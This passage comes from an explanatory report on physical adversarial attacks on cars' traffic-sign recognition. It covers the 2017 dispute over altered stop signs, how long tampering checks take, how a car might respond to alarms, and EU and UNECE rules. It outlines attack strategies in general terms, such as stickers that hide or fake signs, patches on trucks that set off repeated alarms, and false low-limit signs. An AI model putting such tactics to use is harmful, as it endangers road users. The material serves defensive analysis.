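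### The 2017 objection in hindsight

The car tests are also relevant to an early dispute. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photographs and videos of the stop signs that Eykholt's team had altered. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues explained that the original test had cropped each sign closely and scaled it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector places its boxes less precisely, so the pattern shifts within the box. It also works from more pixels and can use the sign's surroundings. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

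Such patterns appeared within months, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), and then in *ShapeShifter*. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a real stop sign, and other stickers that made it report stop signs that did not exist. The title's "currently" was therefore soon out of date. The paper's underlying point, that fooling a classifier is weak evidence of being able to fool a whole system, has held up better, and the 28 failures in commercial cars support it.

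Lu and colleagues also thought that a pattern that fooled a detector only occasionally was more likely to exist, but would be much less of a nuisance. Memory makes such a pattern even less of a nuisance in hiding attacks, but they may be wrong about appearing attacks, because one success can be enough.

### How much time a check has

Suppose a camera can first read a stop sign from 60 metres, and the car brakes at a comfortable 2.5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is about 39 metres from 50 km/h. The remaining 21 metres give the car about 1.5 seconds to detect the sign, check it and decide. From 70 km/h, stopping takes 76 metres, so the car has no time to check the sign unless the camera can read it from farther away.

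The table compares that allowance with the speeds reported for some of the methods.

| Method | Time per check | Checks completed in 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | 0.0012 s | 1,250 |
| Canary | about 0.1 s | 15 |
| PatchCleanser with 36 masks, general photographs | 0.67 s | 2 |
| SentiNet | about 2.5 s | 0 |
| PAD | about 30 s | 0 |

These times were measured on different computers, most of which have more processing power than a car can spare for one task. The fastest method, GhostBusters, would miss most stickers.

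Speed limit signs allow more time, because a new limit applies only from the sign onwards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets technical rules for speed assistance in new cars, gives the system until 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign to determine the limit. At 50 km/h, a system that can first read the sign at 60 metres has about 6.3 seconds, enough for SentiNet to complete two checks. A slow detector may therefore be usable for a sign that raises the limit, where waiting does little harm, but not for a stop sign.

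### What the car should do after an alarm

A car needs a safe way to drive when it cannot read a sign reliably, even if nobody attacks the sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them. An attacker can also put a bag over a sign, which takes far less skill than computing an adversarial sticker. On this view, the car's control system should handle sign errors safely, and a classifier that resists attacks but reads ordinary signs less well is not obviously an improvement.

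The argument is strong for attacks that hide a sign, since the car is then in the same situation as when a sign is missing. It is weaker for a 35 altered to read 85, because the car then reads a definite but wrong speed limit, which doesn't trigger its procedure for missing signs. An alarm can trigger that procedure. The car's possible responses to an alarm differ in how much harm they do when the alarm is false, and in what an attacker gains by causing a false alarm.

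| Response | Harm when the alarm is false | What an attacker gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sign | The car misses a genuine stop sign or limit | A hiding attack that need not fool the recogniser |
| Trust the map | The car follows an outdated limit | The old, higher limit at roadworks |
| Slow down | Traffic behind has to brake | Disruption, or a collision from behind |
| Alert the driver | Distraction and lost trust | Drivers who ignore or switch off the warnings |
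| Report for repair | A wasted inspection | A backlog that delays real repairs |

#### Ignoring the sign or trusting the map

Ignoring flagged signs is hard to justify at the assumed rates. The car would ignore 9,999 genuine signs to avoid obeying 95 attacked ones, so the policy reduces total harm only if obeying an attacked sign is on average more than 105 times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one.

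Trusting the map looks much better, but it can still introduce errors. If 1% of genuine signs set off an alarm and the map is wrong about 1% of signs, the car replaces a correct reading with a wrong one at about one sign in 10,000, which is as often as it meets an attacked sign in the example. The true figure could be higher, because the map is most likely to be wrong at roadworks, where temporary signs are often dirty or unusual.

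#### Slowing down

Complaints about "phantom braking", where a car slows for no visible reason, provide evidence on the harm of needless slowing. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, examined 695,000 Teslas. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers usually overrode the slowing by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

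Harder braking may be more dangerous. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes a French driver whose Peugeot reportedly braked fully on a motorway at about 120 km/h, causing a rear-end collision. Drivers had submitted more than 300 further detailed accounts by mid-2025, and France and Belgium opened inquiries. These are drivers' reports, and most of them probably have nothing to do with signs.

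Brussels Signal, however, lists cars that slowed on a motorway because they read a limit on a parallel road, a 70 limit meant only for an exit, or a small limit sign on the back of a truck. Nobody had tampered with those signs, so a tampering detector should accept them all as genuine. It would not prevent this kind of false braking, and its own false alarms could cause more.

Slowing early and gently is the least risky way to slow, but an attack can leave too little time for it. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 85 km/h. Alterations to the sign delayed its detection, and the car stopped about 10 metres past it. When the car instead used the sign's apparent height to estimate the distance to it, and braked as hard as that distance required, it stopped several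 metres before the sign. In a separate test, the car also stopped in time when a side camera could trigger full braking.

Neither measure has to recognise tampering, so neither can raise a false alarm about it. But the braking is severe. In one test with both measures, the car began to brake 38 metres from the altered sign. Stopping from 85 km/h in that distance takes about 7.3 m/s², which is three times the comfortable rate given above and possibly more than a car can manage on a wet road. Romano Martinez and colleagues also drew their altered signs by hand in the style of published attacks, so the tests did not include a pattern computed to fool both cameras.

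#### Alerting the driver and reporting the sign

Each alert does little harm, but drivers who got three unnecessary ones a day would soon learn to ignore them. Alerts also work only if a driver is watching the road and can still read the sign.

False alarms matter least when the car's response is to report the sign for repair, because many cars pass the same sign. If 1,000 cars pass a clean sign and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, the road authority receives about ten reports. With a 95% detection rate, an attacked sign would produce about 950. The authority could therefore limit inspections to signs that more than half of the cars flag. This relies on the cars making independent errors, but cars with the same software may all flag the same harmless graffiti. Reports also come too late to protect the first cars that pass an attacked sign.

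### Alarms provoked on purpose

It is easier for an attacker to trigger the detector than to evade it. The sticker doesn't have to fool the recogniser or look natural, and a printed copy of a published patch may be enough, since many detectors were trained on those patterns. If the car ignores flagged signs, such a sticker in the corner of a stop sign makes the car drive past it, even though the recogniser identifies the sign correctly.

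The sticker doesn't have to be on a sign if the detector checks the whole frame. Ma and colleagues suggest billboards, clothing and the backs of vehicles as places for their false signs. A patch on the back of a truck could keep setting off alarms in the car behind for as long as it followed the truck.

A car can remove most of the incentive to trigger false alarms by never letting an alarm make it drive less cautiously. If the recogniser reads a flagged sign as "stop" and the map also shows a stop sign, the car should stop. If a flagged sign and the map give different speed limits, following the lower one prevents an attacker from raising the car's speed. This rule fails when someone places a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway, because following the lower limit there is dangerous. Slowing gradually, and limiting how far the car slows for a flagged sign alone, would reduce but not eliminate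 the harm in both cases.

### What the rules require

European rules already account for cars misreading some signs. Under the regulation on speed assistance, a new car must show the driver the speed limit and either warn about speeding or control the speed. A warning is enough, although Brussels Signal describes automatic speed adjustment as mandatory. The system may find the limit from signs, infrastructure signals, map data or a combination of these.

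The requirement to recognise signs within 2.0 seconds excludes signs with significant damage, such as vandalism, that materially affects their appearance. A car can therefore meet the requirement without being tested on a tampered sign. A broader clause requires makers to design the system to avoid or minimise errors in real driving, but it gives no figure for tampering.

The European Commission also requires the car to give a distinct signal when certain circumstances leave the system without a speed limit. If the car displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside the number. The same display would suit a flagged sign, since it gives the driver a best guess and marks it as uncertain. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

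UNECE, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, covers cybersecurity in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). To get a type of vehicle approved, the maker must assess its risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against them, and take measures to detect and prevent attacks. The maker must also keep data that allows later analysis and report on its monitoring at least once a year.

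It is less clear whether a sticker on a road sign counts as a cyberattack. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker touches none of them. Its annex of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, but the example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and the annex does not mention altered road signs. The remedy listed for this threat is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does nothing against someone who never touches the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help, but it lists this as a remedy for falsified vehicle data.

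Despite that omission, makers must still consider attacks on signs, because the assessment must cover "any other relevant risk". A workshop summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) also warns against treating the annex as a checklist. Since attacks on signs are well documented, a maker would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant to a car that acts on the signs it reads. But the regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate.

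The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A maker that installs a tampering detector would therefore have to justify the detector's missed attacks and false alarms, and the car's response to both, without a fixed figure to meet.
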